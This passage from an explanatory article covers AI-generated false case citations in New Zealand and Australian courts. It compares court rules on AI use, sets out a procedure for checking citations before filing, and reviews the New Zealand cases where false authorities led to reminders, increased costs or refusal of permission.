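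The version for non-lawyers is the most outdated. It says chatbots cannot produce documents that meet the requirements of New Zealand courts, but the Office of the Chief Justice now says AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers are often "well-written and helpful to the court". It also says chatbots cannot "reach logical conclusions, even when given relevant facts", which is no longer true of the best models. A reader who notices these mistakes might also dismiss the warnings about fake cases, which still hold and which the Federal Court of Australia repeated almost word for word in 2026.

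### Stricter rules in Australia

Australian courts mostly regulate AI through practice notes, their published instructions on how to conduct cases. The strictest is the Supreme Court of New South Wales's Practice Note SC Gen 23, which took effect in February 2025. It requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare written submissions to verify "in the body of the submissions" that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the proceedings. Other courts in the state have adopted the note, and the same wording appears in the Land and Environment Court of NSW's *Practice Note Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Gen AI*.

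If Mr Jones had filed in New South Wales, he would have had to verify that the Teddy case existed, that its reference was accurate and that it was relevant. The case existed, but its reference was wrong and it was not relevant, so anyone who honestly checked all three would have caught the problem.

The New South Wales rules on evidence go further. Williams and colleagues explain that an affidavit (a sworn written statement) must state that AI did not generate its content, and that an expert needs the court's permission to use AI in a report. Using AI to prepare an exhibit also requires permission. Under the District Court of NSW's *District Court General Practice Note 2*, the application must name the program and its version and explain the benefit.

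Andrew Bell, the state's Chief Justice, told lawyers in December 2024 that the profession could not allow inaccuracy and "dare I say laziness" (Lawyers Weekly, *Not a substitute*). He later called himself "unapologetic" about being more cautious than other courts, but accepted that better technology might address some of his concerns (Lawyers Weekly, *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive Gen AI rule*). In November 2025, he invited lawyers to comment on the practice note (Bell, 2025, *Statement regarding use of Gen AI*). UNSW's list of Australian court rules, *GenAI use in litigation* (2026), marked the note as under review, and Williams and colleagues treated it as in force in September 2026.

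Three other Australian courts issued new rules in the autumn of 2026, and none of them copied the New South Wales statement. The first was the Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026), dated 16 April. When someone has used AI to prepare a document, the court expects the person responsible for it to have confirmed that the authorities "exist and support the proposition stated". This addresses misattributed propositions more directly than the New South Wales requirement of relevance, since a case can be relevant to a dispute without supporting the sentence it is cited for. The confirmation does not have to be in writing, but the court's ordinary rules already require a lawyer or party to sign most documents.

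The Federal Court does require disclosure for some evidence. A witness or expert must disclose at the start of the document if AI summarised or analysed information that they rely on. They must also disclose AI-generated images and recordings, and any other use of AI that could affect whether the court admits the evidence or how the court assesses it.

The Supreme Court of Victoria (2026) followed on 14 May with a practice note that gives more practical instructions. Users must verify that each source exists and supports the position attributed to it, using a reliable source such as the free case law database AustLII. They cannot use one AI tool to confirm what another has written, although they may read original judgments stored inside an AI tool. They do not have to disclose AI use automatically, but they "must be prepared" to identify which parts of a document AI produced and explain how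 they verified them, which is hard to do weeks later without a record.

The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) describes a practice direction of 29 May. People using this court, which handles disputes like the one in *Jones*, must verify AI-generated content and adapt it to Australian law. They should also be able to explain which tool they used and how they reviewed its output. A lawyer who engages a private expert must give the expert the practice direction and make sure the expert certifies having read it. The court may respond to misuse by disregarding the material, ordering costs or referring the matter to a regulator.

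| Court | Disclosure of AI use | Written verification of citations | Limits on AI in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand courts | Only if the court asks | No | None specific to AI in the Guidelines |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | Experts, if given permission to use AI | Yes, in submissions prepared with AI | Affidavits must state that AI did not generate their content; experts need permission |
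| Federal Court of Australia | Required for some evidence; otherwise if the court asks | No, but the responsible person must have checked | Must reflect the witness's own knowledge or the expert's own opinion |
| Supreme Court of Victoria | If the court asks | No, but users must be able to explain their checks | Must reflect the person's own knowledge and words |
| Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia | If the court asks | No, but users must verify AI content | Must be authentic; experts must certify that they have read the direction |

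The Australian courts also give more detail on closed tools, which keep a user's information in a controlled environment. In Victoria, a user must check the contract or privacy settings before entering confidential material. New South Wales allows some restricted material into a closed tool, but only for use in the same case and only if nobody will use it to train an AI system. The Federal Court warns that closed tools still carry a risk. A party who obtains documents through a court case generally may not use them for another purpose, and could break that obligation if a tool's output from them is later used in different work.

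Queensland's practice direction covers the accuracy of references in submissions, and Williams and colleagues describe it as the narrowest of those they compared. *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that the court issued guidelines in October 2026 under which lawyers risk disciplinary proceedings and having to pay costs personally. A New Zealand lawyer who also appears in Australia can't assume that habits that satisfy one court will satisfy another.

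### England and Wales

England and Wales started from almost the same position as New Zealand. Their judiciary issued guidance on 12 December 2023, five days after New Zealand's. Lawyers did not have to state that they had used AI, but judges might need to remind them of their duty to be accurate, according to Stevens & Bolton's *Using AI in court proceedings?* (2023). The judiciary has since revised the guidance, and *Judicial AI Guidance Update Shows Caution Still Prevails* (Savill, Vandercruyssen and Evans, 2025) describes it as still cautious. The guidance is for judges and tribunal members, not for the people who file documents.

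England may adopt rules on using AI to prepare court documents. A working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice, consulted on the subject until 14 April 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council working group on use of AI*. The Council has since published a report. On 9 November 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported that a judge had told experts to be open about using AI, in line with one of the report's recommendations. A recommendation is not yet a rule of court, so anyone filing in England should check the current rules first.

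### The case for and against a verification statement

The case for New Zealand's approach is that the duty to be accurate already covers everything a person files, whether or not AI produced it. A rule that applies only to AI needs a definition of AI. The New South Wales definition, for example, excludes spell-checkers, search engines and dedicated legal research software. A lawyer using a legal publisher's AI tool, like those in which Magesh and colleagues found errors, would have to work out whether the tool counts as research software.

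Disclosure also shows a judge how someone wrote a document, but not whether it is accurate. Failing to check citations is more dangerous than failing to disclose AI use. The Victorian Law Reform Commission similarly concluded that disclosure is "less meaningful than checking accuracy", as quoted in Hall & Wilcox's *Supreme Court of Victoria issues AI guidelines for court users*.

That argument works against disclosure but is much weaker against a verification statement, which is about accuracy. A person who has to write "I have checked that these cases exist and support what I say" is prompted to consider whether that is true when they file, while they can still correct the document. The statement also makes ignorance a weaker excuse. Ms Chen told the Supreme Court that she had used the hallucinated authorities in good faith. If she had needed to sign such a statement, she would have had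 to look the cases up, leave them out, or tell the court something untrue.

The weakness of requiring a signed statement is that a person careless enough to file unchecked citations may also sign without checking them. Some will ask a chatbot whether the cases are real and sign in good faith. The New South Wales requirement applies only to people who used AI, so someone who wants to hide that can leave the statement out. Requiring a statement with every submission would close this gap and avoid having to define AI, but it would add a small task for the many lawyers who already check their citations.

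Evidence on whether any of these rules reduces false citations is thin. The closest figure comes from a census by Victoria's legal regulator, in which only 29.1% of the lawyers surveyed had read the state's existing court guidelines on AI, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Court user guidelines to support safe use of AI*. Guidelines can't do much for lawyers who haven't read them, and self-represented litigants may be even less likely to find them. This favours putting the requirement on the form people have to fill in. But the census did not measure whether lawyers who had read the guidelines filed fewer false citations.

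Comparing the number of reported cases in New South Wales with the number elsewhere would not show whether the rule works either. A court that takes false citations more seriously may find more of them, so an effective rule could at first appear to make the problem worse. A fairer test would check every citation in a random sample of submissions from before and after a court introduced a verification statement, and do the same for a court that did not introduce one.

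The Federal Court of Australia plans to use the disclosures it receives to review its practice note. They could give some idea of how often people use AI to prepare evidence. They will reveal less about its use in submissions, where false citations usually appear, because the court does not require automatic disclosure for submissions.

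## How to check citations before filing

Someone has to check the citations whether or not a court requires a verification statement, and the Guidelines don't explain how. According to the New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law AI*, the British tribunal that hears immigration appeals requires legal representatives to confirm that each authority exists, that the citation leads to it, and that the authority supports the point made. The procedure below covers these three checks, along with quotations and later changes in the law.

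1. List every authority in the document, including statutes and footnotes, and write down the point each one supports.
2. Look up the reference in an official or established database.
3. Compare the name, court and year with those in the document.
4. Open the judgment and find the passage the document relies on.
5. Read enough of the judgment to decide whether it supports the point.
6. Compare each quotation with the original, word for word.
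7. Check whether a later court has reversed or rejected the decision, or Parliament has amended the statute.
8. Record who checked each authority, when, and what they opened.

Looking up each citation before reading the judgment saves time, because there is no need to read further when the look-up fails. Writing down the point the citation is meant to support before starting also makes the check stricter. Otherwise it is easy to accept a judgment just because it is on roughly the right subject.

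### Where to look

A New Zealander can check most recent decisions of the senior courts for free.

| Source | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Courts of New Zealand website | All Supreme Court judgments; Court of Appeal and High Court judgments of public interest, for 90 days | Free |
| Judicial Decisions Online | All Supreme Court judgments; most from the Court of Appeal since 2003 and the High Court since 2005 | Free |
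| NZLII | Supreme Court from 2004, Court of Appeal from 1888, High Court from 1847, and many tribunals, with gaps | Free |
| District Court website | A sample of decisions | Free |
| New Zealand Legislation | Official copies of Acts, Bills and secondary legislation | Free |
| Lexis+ | New Zealand Law Reports, many unreported judgments, and the CaseBase citator | Subscription |
| Westlaw NZ | Specialist reports, such as those on family law and court procedure, and the KeyCite citator | Subscription |

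The dates for Judicial Decisions Online, a Ministry of Justice database, come from Courts of New Zealand. Those for the New Zealand Legal Information Institute (NZLII) come from the New Zealand Law Society's *Case Law (New Zealand)*. *Tools for Legal Research*, a University of Auckland guide (Doughty and Buller, 2025), describes NZLII's collection as "extensive but incomplete".

A failed search is stronger evidence of a wrong citation for some courts than for others. The Supreme Court's judgments are all online, so a citation to one that can't be found is almost certainly wrong. Failing to find a High Court judgment from 2015 is suspicious, but the judgment could be unpublished, like the one in *Jones*. Failing to find a District Court decision proves very little, because that court deals with about 200,000 matters a year and publishes only a sample.

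Very recent judgments can also be missing, because the Ministry of Justice waits at least three days before adding a decision to Judicial Decisions Online. Some older research tools are no longer updated. The New Zealand Law Society's *Databases* lists Linxplus, an index of judgments and journals, as an archived version from 31 March 2026, so it can't include *Chen*.

Anyone with internet access can look up a neutral citation from the Supreme Court, and most from the Court of Appeal and High Court. Liu and colleagues describe a Canadian tribunal that expected litigants to check citations this way, because Canada has one free database covering all its courts. The law firm Rainey Collins argues that self-represented litigants usually cannot verify AI citations because they lack access to paid databases. This is partly true, since they may have trouble getting an older case from a printed series,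 and the best tools for tracing a case's later history cost money.

Citations to statutes also need checking. The English Law Society's *Our library team look at increasingly common enquiries* describes a false reference in which an AI tool had apparently joined a British regulation number to the title of a Maltese law. New Zealand's official legislation site has every version of an Act in force since 2008. The relevant version is often the one in force when the events happened. Ms Chen's first loan dated from January 2021, so someone checking her argument would need the consumer credit legislation as it stood then, and any later amendments that applied to existing loans.

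### Reading the judgment

Small differences in a case name are usually harmless. The Courts of New Zealand page for the Mainzeal litigation, *Peter Gomm, Rt Hon Jennifer Mary Shipley and Clive William Charles Tilby* (2023), has three appellants in its title, but the judgment begins with a fourth, Richard Yan. If none of the parties match, the citation is false. A citation with the right name and court can still lead to the wrong judgment. The Mainzeal page lists two Supreme Court judgments. [2021] NZSC 109 only gave permission to appeal, and [2023] NZSC 113 decided the appeal.

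Modern New Zealand judgments have numbered paragraphs that are the same in every copy, so a document should cite the paragraph, as in "[2026] NZSC 1 at [7]". The judge and the other side can then go straight to it. If the person checking can't find a paragraph to cite, the case probably doesn't support the point.

Searching the judgment for a key word is a good start, but the passage it finds may be a party's argument, a summary of the lower court's decision or a dissenting judge's view. In Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026), the software company Filevine gives the example of *Knight v. Baptist Hospital of Miami*, an American employment case. A brief cited it to show that disciplining similar employees differently is evidence that an employer's stated reason is false, but the court had found that the employees were not in a similar position. The safest approach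 is to read the whole section on the issue, then the result.

A quotation can be false even when the rest of the citation is right. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a real court filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but quoted words about a lawyer's duty to supervise that appear nowhere in the opinion. A lawyer can check a quotation by searching the judgment for a distinctive phrase of four or five words, then comparing the rest by eye. If the search fails, a shorter phrase may work, since a line break in a PDF can hide a match.

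### Checking what happened later

A citator is a database that shows whether a case went to appeal and how later judges treated it. Thompson's *Using Case Citators* lists the three main ones for New Zealand: CaseBase on Lexis, KeyCite on Westlaw, and LawCite, which is free on NZLII. CaseBase and KeyCite use coloured symbols. Red means a court reversed the decision, or a later court disapproved or overruled it on at least one point of law. Yellow can mean a later court distinguished it, finding an important difference in the facts. Green means later courts applied, followed or upheld it.

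Thompson advises reading the notes beside the symbol as well as checking its colour. A case with a red symbol may still be good law on a different point, and a green symbol does not show that the case supports the sentence citing it. Someone without a subscription can use LawCite, then search Judicial Decisions Online for later judgments that mention the case by name. The person checking should also confirm that the wording of the statute the court was interpreting hasn't changed.

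### Unreported and suppressed judgments

An unreported judgment is one that no printed series of law reports has published. Many are free online under a neutral citation. Others have only a court registry, file number and date, which can be awkward to search for. The Supreme Court once cited a High Court judgment as "HC Auckland CIV-2010-404-6442, 17 December 2010". The legal database vLex lists it as *Dorchester Finance Ltd v Deloitte and Anor*, with the neutral citation [2010] NZHC 2294 and the file number CIV-2010-404-006442. A search for the shorter file number could miss it because the vLex version has two extra zeros.

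The Ministry of Justice publishes a suppressed judgment if it has a version that complies with the restriction. That version may use invented names, as *Jones* does. If no version is online, the person checking should ask the registry of the court that gave the judgment. For District Court decisions, the Law Society's page links to a form for requesting court documents, and the court may charge a fee. A party to the case will usually have a copy already, but must still obey any limits on publishing it.

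If the registry won't release the judgment, the filer should not rely on it directly, because they can't honestly confirm what is in a judgment they have never seen. If a published appeal judgment describes what the lower court decided, the filer can cite that description and make clear that it comes from the appeal judgment.

### The three false authorities in *Chen*

The Supreme Court of New Zealand gave three examples of Ms Chen's false authorities in footnote 15 of *Chen*. The procedure would have caught all three, though not all at the same step.

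She cited "Peterson v Forbes 1997 2 NZLR 216 (CA)" as emphasising that courts look at substance over form under the Credit Contracts and Consumer Finance Act 2003. This is impossible because Parliament passed the Act six years after the supposed decision. Looking up the citation also shows that the case does not exist. The closest real case the Court found, *Tui Foods Ltd v New Zealand Milk Corporation Ltd* (1997), begins two pages earlier in the same volume of the New Zealand Law Reports. In that case, which the High Court decided, not the Court of Appeal, one milk company tried to stop another from using similar packaging.

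This real case also shows why a checker shouldn't be too strict about small details. Its dates are in November 1996, but it appears in a 1997 volume, and law report references use the volume's year. The Supreme Court's footnote calls the company "Tui Food Ltd", without the "s".

"Vélez v Ticketmaster NZ Limited 2023 NZSC 113" is also an invented case, which Ms Chen cited on whether a statute can make a contract unenforceable. Its number belongs to a real case, *Yan v Mainzeal Property and Construction Ltd*, about the duties of company directors. Looking up the number and comparing the names would have exposed the error in seconds.

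"Dorchester Finance Ltd v Deloitte [2012] NZCA 226" passes the look-up, and the name, court and year all match. The case was about an accounting firm's fee, but Ms Chen cited it as a case about oppressive lending, which sounds plausible for a finance company. Perpetual Trust, the trustee for investors who had lent money to Dorchester, hired Deloitte for advice. Dorchester argued that the fee was too old to claim under Deloitte's terms, so Perpetual should not pay it and then recover the money from Dorchester. The High Court and Court of Appeal disagreed. The citation fails only at step 5, when someone reads the judgment.

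Even someone who correctly cites *Dorchester* for how courts read such time limits would still need to check its later history. The Supreme Court refused leave to appeal in *Dorchester Finance Ltd v Deloitte* [2012] NZSC 78. The judges were "minded to agree" with the lower courts about the time limit but did not decide the point, because they thought the case turned on a one-off clause in a trust deed. The result stands, but the Supreme Court did not endorse all the reasoning behind it.

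When a citation fails a check, it is better to delete it and research the point again from the beginning than to substitute the nearest real case. Replacing "Vélez v Ticketmaster" with *Yan v Mainzeal* would make the name and number agree, but Ms Chen would then be citing a real case that doesn't support her point.

### What the shortcuts miss

Asking the chatbot to check the citations is the least reliable shortcut, because it can confirm its own mistakes. In *Ayinde*, the case the Supreme Court cited in both judgments, the English court held that lawyers must check authoritative sources even if they have asked the AI to flag uncertainty in its answer.

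If you searched only for the case name, *Dorchester* would pass the check, but you still wouldn't know which judgment Ms Chen meant. The dispute produced judgments in the High Court, Court of Appeal and Supreme Court, all with almost the same name.

A working link proves only that a page exists. A chatbot could attach a genuine link for [2023] NZSC 113 to the name "Vélez v Ticketmaster", and a user who didn't read the first page would think the citation was sound. Search engines can also mislead, because many now put an AI-written answer above the results. According to the Law Society's summary, lawyers in the Australian case *Pasuengos* filed three invented cases after relying on an AI-assisted Google search.

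A headnote is a summary at the start of a law report, written by the publisher and not part of the judgment, according to the New Zealand Law Reports' *FAQs*. The catchwords above it can be even less helpful. Those for *Tui Foods* include "Whether colour may be subject of protection", which gives a question the court considered without its answer. The courts' own summaries have the same limitation as headnotes. The New Zealand Supreme Court's press summary of *Yan v Mainzeal Property and Construction Limited* (2023) states that only the full judgment is authoritative.

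### Automated citation checkers

Automated checkers extract the citations from a document and look them up. They are good at finding invented cases. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes a journalist's test of one checker on the filing from *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case in which a judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. CiteCheck AI identified all the invented cases in about 50 seconds. But it relies on CourtListener, a free database of American judgments, so it is little use for New Zealand cases.

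A checker can also reject genuine cases that its database lacks. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Across the whole test, only 40.8% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error, even when it had search tools. A person therefore has to investigate each warning before deleting anything.

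Checkers are less reliable at deciding whether a real case supports a point. GPT-5 with search tools caught 83.2% of the misstated holdings that Liu and colleagues planted, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references. The free databases often lacked the official page numbers. New Zealand judgments largely avoid this problem because their paragraphs are numbered.

Verma found the same weakness even when models had the cited text, so missing page numbers don't fully explain it. He took real citations from American court opinions and briefs and altered some of them. He then gave each model the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page or case, and asked whether that text supported the paragraph. The models caught 93–100% of the errors when he had substituted an unrelated case. When he had changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37–61% in court opinions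 and 52–83% in briefs. They often accepted a page because it was on the same topic.

Some of these altered citations may have been acceptable, since another page of the same case can support the same point. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84–88% of the time, so wrong labels could explain some of the apparent misses, but probably not most.

The models that caught more errors also tended to raise more false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong page references but flagged 34.9% of the correct citations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 4.1% of the correct citations but caught just 36.5% of the wrong page references. At those rates, GPT-4o would raise about four false alarms in a document with 12 correct citations, while Opus 4.6 would raise about one in every two such documents. Newer models may do better.

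For New Zealand documents, the New Zealand Law Society's *AI research tools and training* recommends Lexis Argument Analyser for checking citations against Lexis's collection. Lawyers can use it in the Society's libraries and in courthouse lawyers' rooms. The tool stores uploaded documents only temporarily and does not use them for training, according to the Society's *Lexis+ and Argument Analyser*. Even so, the Society tells lawyers not to upload privileged or confidential material to its AI tools.

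It makes sense to run a citation checker before the manual check to catch obvious errors early. The filer still needs to read the cited sources, even if the checker finds no errors.

### The Law Society's checking service

The New Zealand Law Society's librarians will check AI-generated citations for a fee. According to the Society's *Library Services*, they can confirm that a case exists and comes from the right jurisdiction, that the citation, facts and quotations are correct, and that no court has overruled it. They also check whether the case is a known hallucination and whether it supports the point of law. Because they use paid databases and a print collection, the service is particularly useful for older cases.

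The New Zealand Law Society's *Briefing the library team* asks users to provide the full citation, a deadline and a limit on time or cost, and to say if they suspect that AI produced the citation. The request should also include the sentence that the case is meant to support, since the librarians can't check whether the case supports it otherwise. They do not give legal opinions, so the lawyer still has to decide whether the authority helps the client's case. The instructions are written for lawyers, so a self-represented litigant should first ask whether the library will accept the request.

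### A check record and a time budget

A check record can be a simple table. This example uses the three authorities from *Chen* and one sound citation, with made-up initials and dates.

| Authority as cited | Point it is cited for | What the checker found | Later history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jones v Family Court at Whangārei* [2026] NZSC 1 at [7] | People filing submissions must ensure that authorities are genuine and correctly cited | Courts website: name, court and year match; paragraph 7 supports the point | Quoted in *Chen* [2026] NZSC 40 at [16] | Keep (AB, 3 Dec) |
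| "Peterson v Forbes 1997 2 NZLR 216 (CA)" | Substance over form under a 2003 Act | No such case; the date is impossible | Not checked | Delete (AB, 3 Dec) |
| "Vélez v Ticketmaster NZ Limited 2023 NZSC 113" | When a statute makes a contract unenforceable | Courts website: the number belongs to *Yan v Mainzeal* | Not checked | Delete (AB, 3 Dec) |
| *Dorchester Finance Ltd v Deloitte* [2012] NZCA 226 | Oppressive lending | NZLII: name, court and year match; the case is about an accounting firm's fee | Leave to appeal refused, [2012] NZSC 78 | Delete (AB, 4 Dec) |

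The checker should record a paragraph number for every authority that stays in the document, because this makes the record harder to fill in without reading the judgments. The checker should also save a copy of each judgment. If possible, someone other than the drafter should do the check, because the drafter already believes that the authorities support the document.

The times below are also only an illustration, for a document with 12 authorities. Long judgments or unfamiliar law could easily double them.

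| Task | Minutes per authority | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List the authorities and their points | – | 15 |
| Look up each reference and match the details | 4 | 48 |
| Find the passage and read it in context | 20 | 240 |
| Compare quotations | 3 | 36 |
| Check later history | 5 | 60 |
| Fill in the record | 2 | 24 |
| Trace two authorities that are hard to find | 30 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **483 (about 8 hours)** |

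Reading the authorities takes half the total time, so people in a hurry are most likely to skip it. Listing the authorities and looking them up takes about an hour and would have exposed "Peterson v Forbes" and "Vélez v Ticketmaster", but not the misuse of *Dorchester*.

When time is short, it is better to cite fewer authorities and read them all. At the same rates, five authorities that are easy to find would take about three hours. The ones to keep are those essential to the argument, preferably recent decisions from the highest court that has dealt with the point. A second or third case for the same point usually adds little. If no checked authority is left for a point, the party can argue from the words of the statute or present the point as its own argument. If the case depends on an authority that nobody has had time to read, the party should ask the court for more time before filing.

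## What happens in New Zealand after a false citation is filed

If the filer misses a false citation, the other side will often find it. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law academic in Auckland, told Newstalk ZB that opponents typically tell the court about a case they can't find, and the court then decides what to do. New Zealand judges have mostly responded by reminding people to check AI output, but at least one litigant has had to pay more in costs.

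### Correcting a filed document

The filer should correct the document as soon as they learn of the error, even if nobody else has noticed it.

1. Check every other authority in the document, since false citations tend to come in groups.
2. Tell the court and the other side in writing which citations are false and where they appear.
3. Withdraw each false citation and any argument that depends on it.
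4. Ask the court registry how to file a corrected version, and mark the changes in it.
5. Answer truthfully if the judge asks how the error happened.

The letter or memorandum can be short. This made-up example uses an invented case from the Employment Court of New Zealand's *LMN v STC* (2025): "Paragraph 12 of my submissions cites *Fowlie v Stonex (No 2)* [2015] NZEmpC 94. That case does not exist. I withdraw the citation and the sentence it supports. I have read the other five authorities and confirmed that they are correctly cited." The last sentence saves the judge from wondering about the rest of the document, but the filer can include it only if it is true.

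Quietly filing a corrected version is a mistake, because the judge and the other side may be working from the original. If the judge has already decided the case, the filer should still report the error in case the decision relied on it.

A chatbot's opinion cannot replace the missing authority. In *Kipping v Electrical Workers Registration Board* [2025] NZCA 416, a man without a lawyer gave the Court of Appeal an AI tool's answer on whether an isolator switch isolates a circuit. The judges said this took him "no further", according to Thomson Reuters' *New Zealand Court of Appeal evaluates AI-generated content of submission*.

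The English case *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* shows how not to respond. The university's solicitors asked for copies of authorities that turned out to be fictitious. Instead of replying, the claimant's solicitor filed a new application asking the court to disregard the first. His firm withdrew the document and apologised, but the New Zealand Law Society reports that the court still made the firm pay the wasted costs.

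### What the other side should do

An opponent who can't find an authority should write to the filer, list each missing case and where they looked for it, and ask for a copy by a set date. For *Fowlie v Stonex*, the opponent could write that the courts' website has no case of that name and that the number belongs to a dispute between the meat workers' union and the company AFFCO, as Borthwick (2026) found in *Can AI replace your lawyer?*

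Writing "we cannot find this case" is safer than writing "this case does not exist", because some genuine judgments are unpublished. A filer who has a real judgment can then send it. Accusing the filer of using AI achieves little, because the citation is false whatever its source and the accusation may start an argument that nobody can settle.

If the filer doesn't answer, or the hearing is close, the opponent should send the list to the court. They should also respond to the underlying argument, which may be right even though the case cited for it is false. Anyone who wants to ask for costs later should record how long the searches took.

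### What the judge can do

A judge can look up a neutral citation directly. If the case doesn't appear, the judge can ask the filer for a copy or an explanation, and should hear from them before imposing a penalty. The mildest response is to disregard the citation and remind the filer of the Guidelines. A judge can also order a corrected document or make the filer pay costs. Serious cases can be treated as contempt, and lawyers can face professional discipline.

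New Zealand courts usually set costs by a published scale. The Employment Relations Authority, which hears employment disputes before they reach the Employment Court, starts from a standard daily rate. Either can order a party to pay more than the usual amount if the party's conduct made the case longer or more expensive. These "increased costs" are one form of the costs sanction that the Supreme Court mentioned in *Chen*.

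### Cases that ended with a reminder

The earliest of these decisions, *Wikeley v Kea Investments* [2024] NZCA 609, concerned a Kentucky judgment for about US$130 million, which Mr Wikeley and his associates had obtained against Kea based on a supposed coal contract. Kea sued in New Zealand, where the High Court found that the contract was a forgery and that they had obtained the Kentucky judgment by fraud. It ordered Mr Wikeley not to enforce that judgment.

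The appellant, who had no lawyer, filed a memorandum citing cases that were apparently invented. He withdrew it when Kea's lawyers objected. The Court of Appeal took note of a later memorandum and mentioned the first only in a footnote, which Thomson Reuters' *Use of GenAI noted by Court of Appeal* quotes.

Wikeley won part of his appeal despite the false citations. According to the official summary of *Wikeley v Kea Investments Limited* (2024), the Court of Appeal lifted the ban on enforcing the Kentucky judgment because the High Court should have waited for the American appeal process to finish. It upheld the finding of fraud and the awards of damages and costs. Anyone citing the decision today should also read the later Supreme Court judgment, *Kea Investments Ltd v Wikeley* [2026] NZSC 97.

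In *LMN v STC*, a woman was challenging a decision in a dispute with a small rural school. The Employment Court had ordered her to pay $12,000 as security for costs, which is money held in case a claimant loses and owes the other side costs. She asked to pay in instalments until 12 June 2025 and cited "Fowlie v Stonex (No 2) [2015] NZEmpC 94 at [18]" to show that the court considers financial constraints. The judge found that no such case existed and reminded her to check AI output.

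She still got her extension, but the judge increased the size of the instalments because she had not yet paid anything. The judge also ordered her to pay the school $500 in costs, because she had missed the original deadline and her other application had failed. The false citation was not among the reasons. She hadn't needed to cite a case, because the Employment Relations Act already gave the court power to extend the time.

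In August 2025, the Employment Court also found, in *Cunningham v HealthAlliance NZ*, that Mr Cunningham's submissions on two procedural points relied on cases that did not exist. Borthwick looked up the cases' reference numbers and found that one belonged to a costs judgment in favour of Horowhenua District Council and the other to an employment settlement with the tax department.

The false cases in *QTR v BXD* [2025] NZERA 716 first appeared in a workplace dispute, when an employee facing disciplinary action used a document containing legal cases that were "either non-existent or incorrectly cited", according to Business Canterbury. The employer dismissed the employee and complained to the Employment Relations Authority that the employee had put confidential company information into an AI program to prepare their responses.

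The Authority found that the employee had probably uploaded confidential information to a chatbot, and ordered them not to upload any more. The information included internal documents and colleagues' personal details, according to Duncan Cotterill's *AI use in Disciplinary Processes*. The order was about confidentiality, and the employee received only a reminder about using AI in legal proceedings. But false cases in a letter can make an employer ask what the writer typed into the chatbot, so people should check their citations before a dispute reaches court.

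When the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2026) quoted the Guidelines in *Jones*, it cited both *Wikeley* and *QTR* in the same footnote. Judges had already seen the problem in those two cases, but they penalised no one for a false citation. The New Zealand Law Society's *Lawyers are responsible for the contents of court documents* calls this an "educative approach" and says that decision-makers may become stricter. RNZ's *Legal scholar concerned about use of artificial intelligence in court* (2025) reports that Matt Bartlett, another Auckland legal scholar, called the country's guidelines "laissez-faire" after *Wikeley*.

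### Increased costs in *O'Driscoll*

The clearest example of a stricter response is *O'Driscoll v Rehab Co Mobile Limited* [2026] NZERA 106. The applicant, who had no lawyer, relied on cases that did not exist or that nobody could find. MinterEllisonRuddWatts reports that the applicant learned of the Guidelines during the case but still cited non-existent cases in the final submissions. The Employment Relations Authority awarded increased costs, partly for this reason.

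The increase shows that a litigant without a lawyer can have to pay for filing a false citation, which neither *Jones* nor *Chen* shows. It does not show how much a false citation costs, because the false citations were only part of the reason for the increase.

### Refusal of permission in *RAP Holdings*

In *RAP Holdings v Vero Insurance* [2026] NZHC 1819, a false citation counted against a director who wanted to represent his company in court. A company normally needs a lawyer in the High Court, but a judge can allow someone else to represent it. RAP Holdings bought a house in Christchurch in 2016 and later took over the former owners' remaining rights under their insurance policy. It sued Vero over unrepaired earthquake damage.

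The company's only director and shareholder asked permission to represent it. Vero's lawyers said that he had used AI to write the application, which cited an apparently invented case. He did not deny using AI, and he apologised. The judge refused permission and was not confident that the director could deal with the legal issues, given his reliance on AI, according to NZ Lawyer's *High Court prevents director who used AI to draft filing from representing*.

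There were several other reasons. Vero argued that the former owners had no remaining rights to pass on, so the case depended on a difficult legal question. The director had since removed the transfer of rights from the claim, which left the judge unsure of its legal basis. He also lived in the house, which made it harder for him to be objective. He saw the dispute as mainly about facts, when the key issues were legal.

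The judge might well have refused permission even without the false citation. But the citation was relevant in a way it was not in *LMN*, because the judge had to decide whether this man could handle legal argument, and his own application suggested he could not. The refusal may cost the company far more than $500, since it will probably have to hire a lawyer to continue.

### What affected the outcome

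| Case | What was false | What the filer did next | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wikeley* (2024) | Apparently invented cases in a memorandum | Withdrew it when the other side objected | Mention of the Guidelines |
| *LMN* (2025) | One invented case | No response recorded | Reminder |
| *QTR* (2025) | Invented or wrongly cited cases in a workplace document | No correction reported | Reminder |
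| *O'Driscoll* (2026) | Cases that did not exist or that nobody could find | Cited more after a warning | Increased costs |
| *RAP Holdings* (2026) | One apparently invented case | Apologised | One of several reasons for refusing permission |

The prior warning probably made the biggest difference in *O'Driscoll*. Duncan Cotterill's *Generative AI and employment law* cites an earlier decision in the same dispute, [2025] NZERA 746, as reminding parties to make sure their information is accurate. After a warning, a litigant can't plausibly claim not to know that chatbots invent cases, and another reminder seems unlikely to work.

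The other side's expense is harder to separate from the warning, because a litigant who repeats the error makes the opponent search again. In *LMN*, the school had filed only one page in response, so it had little expense to be compensated for. An opponent who can show several hours of wasted searching has a better case for increased costs than one who spotted the error in a minute.

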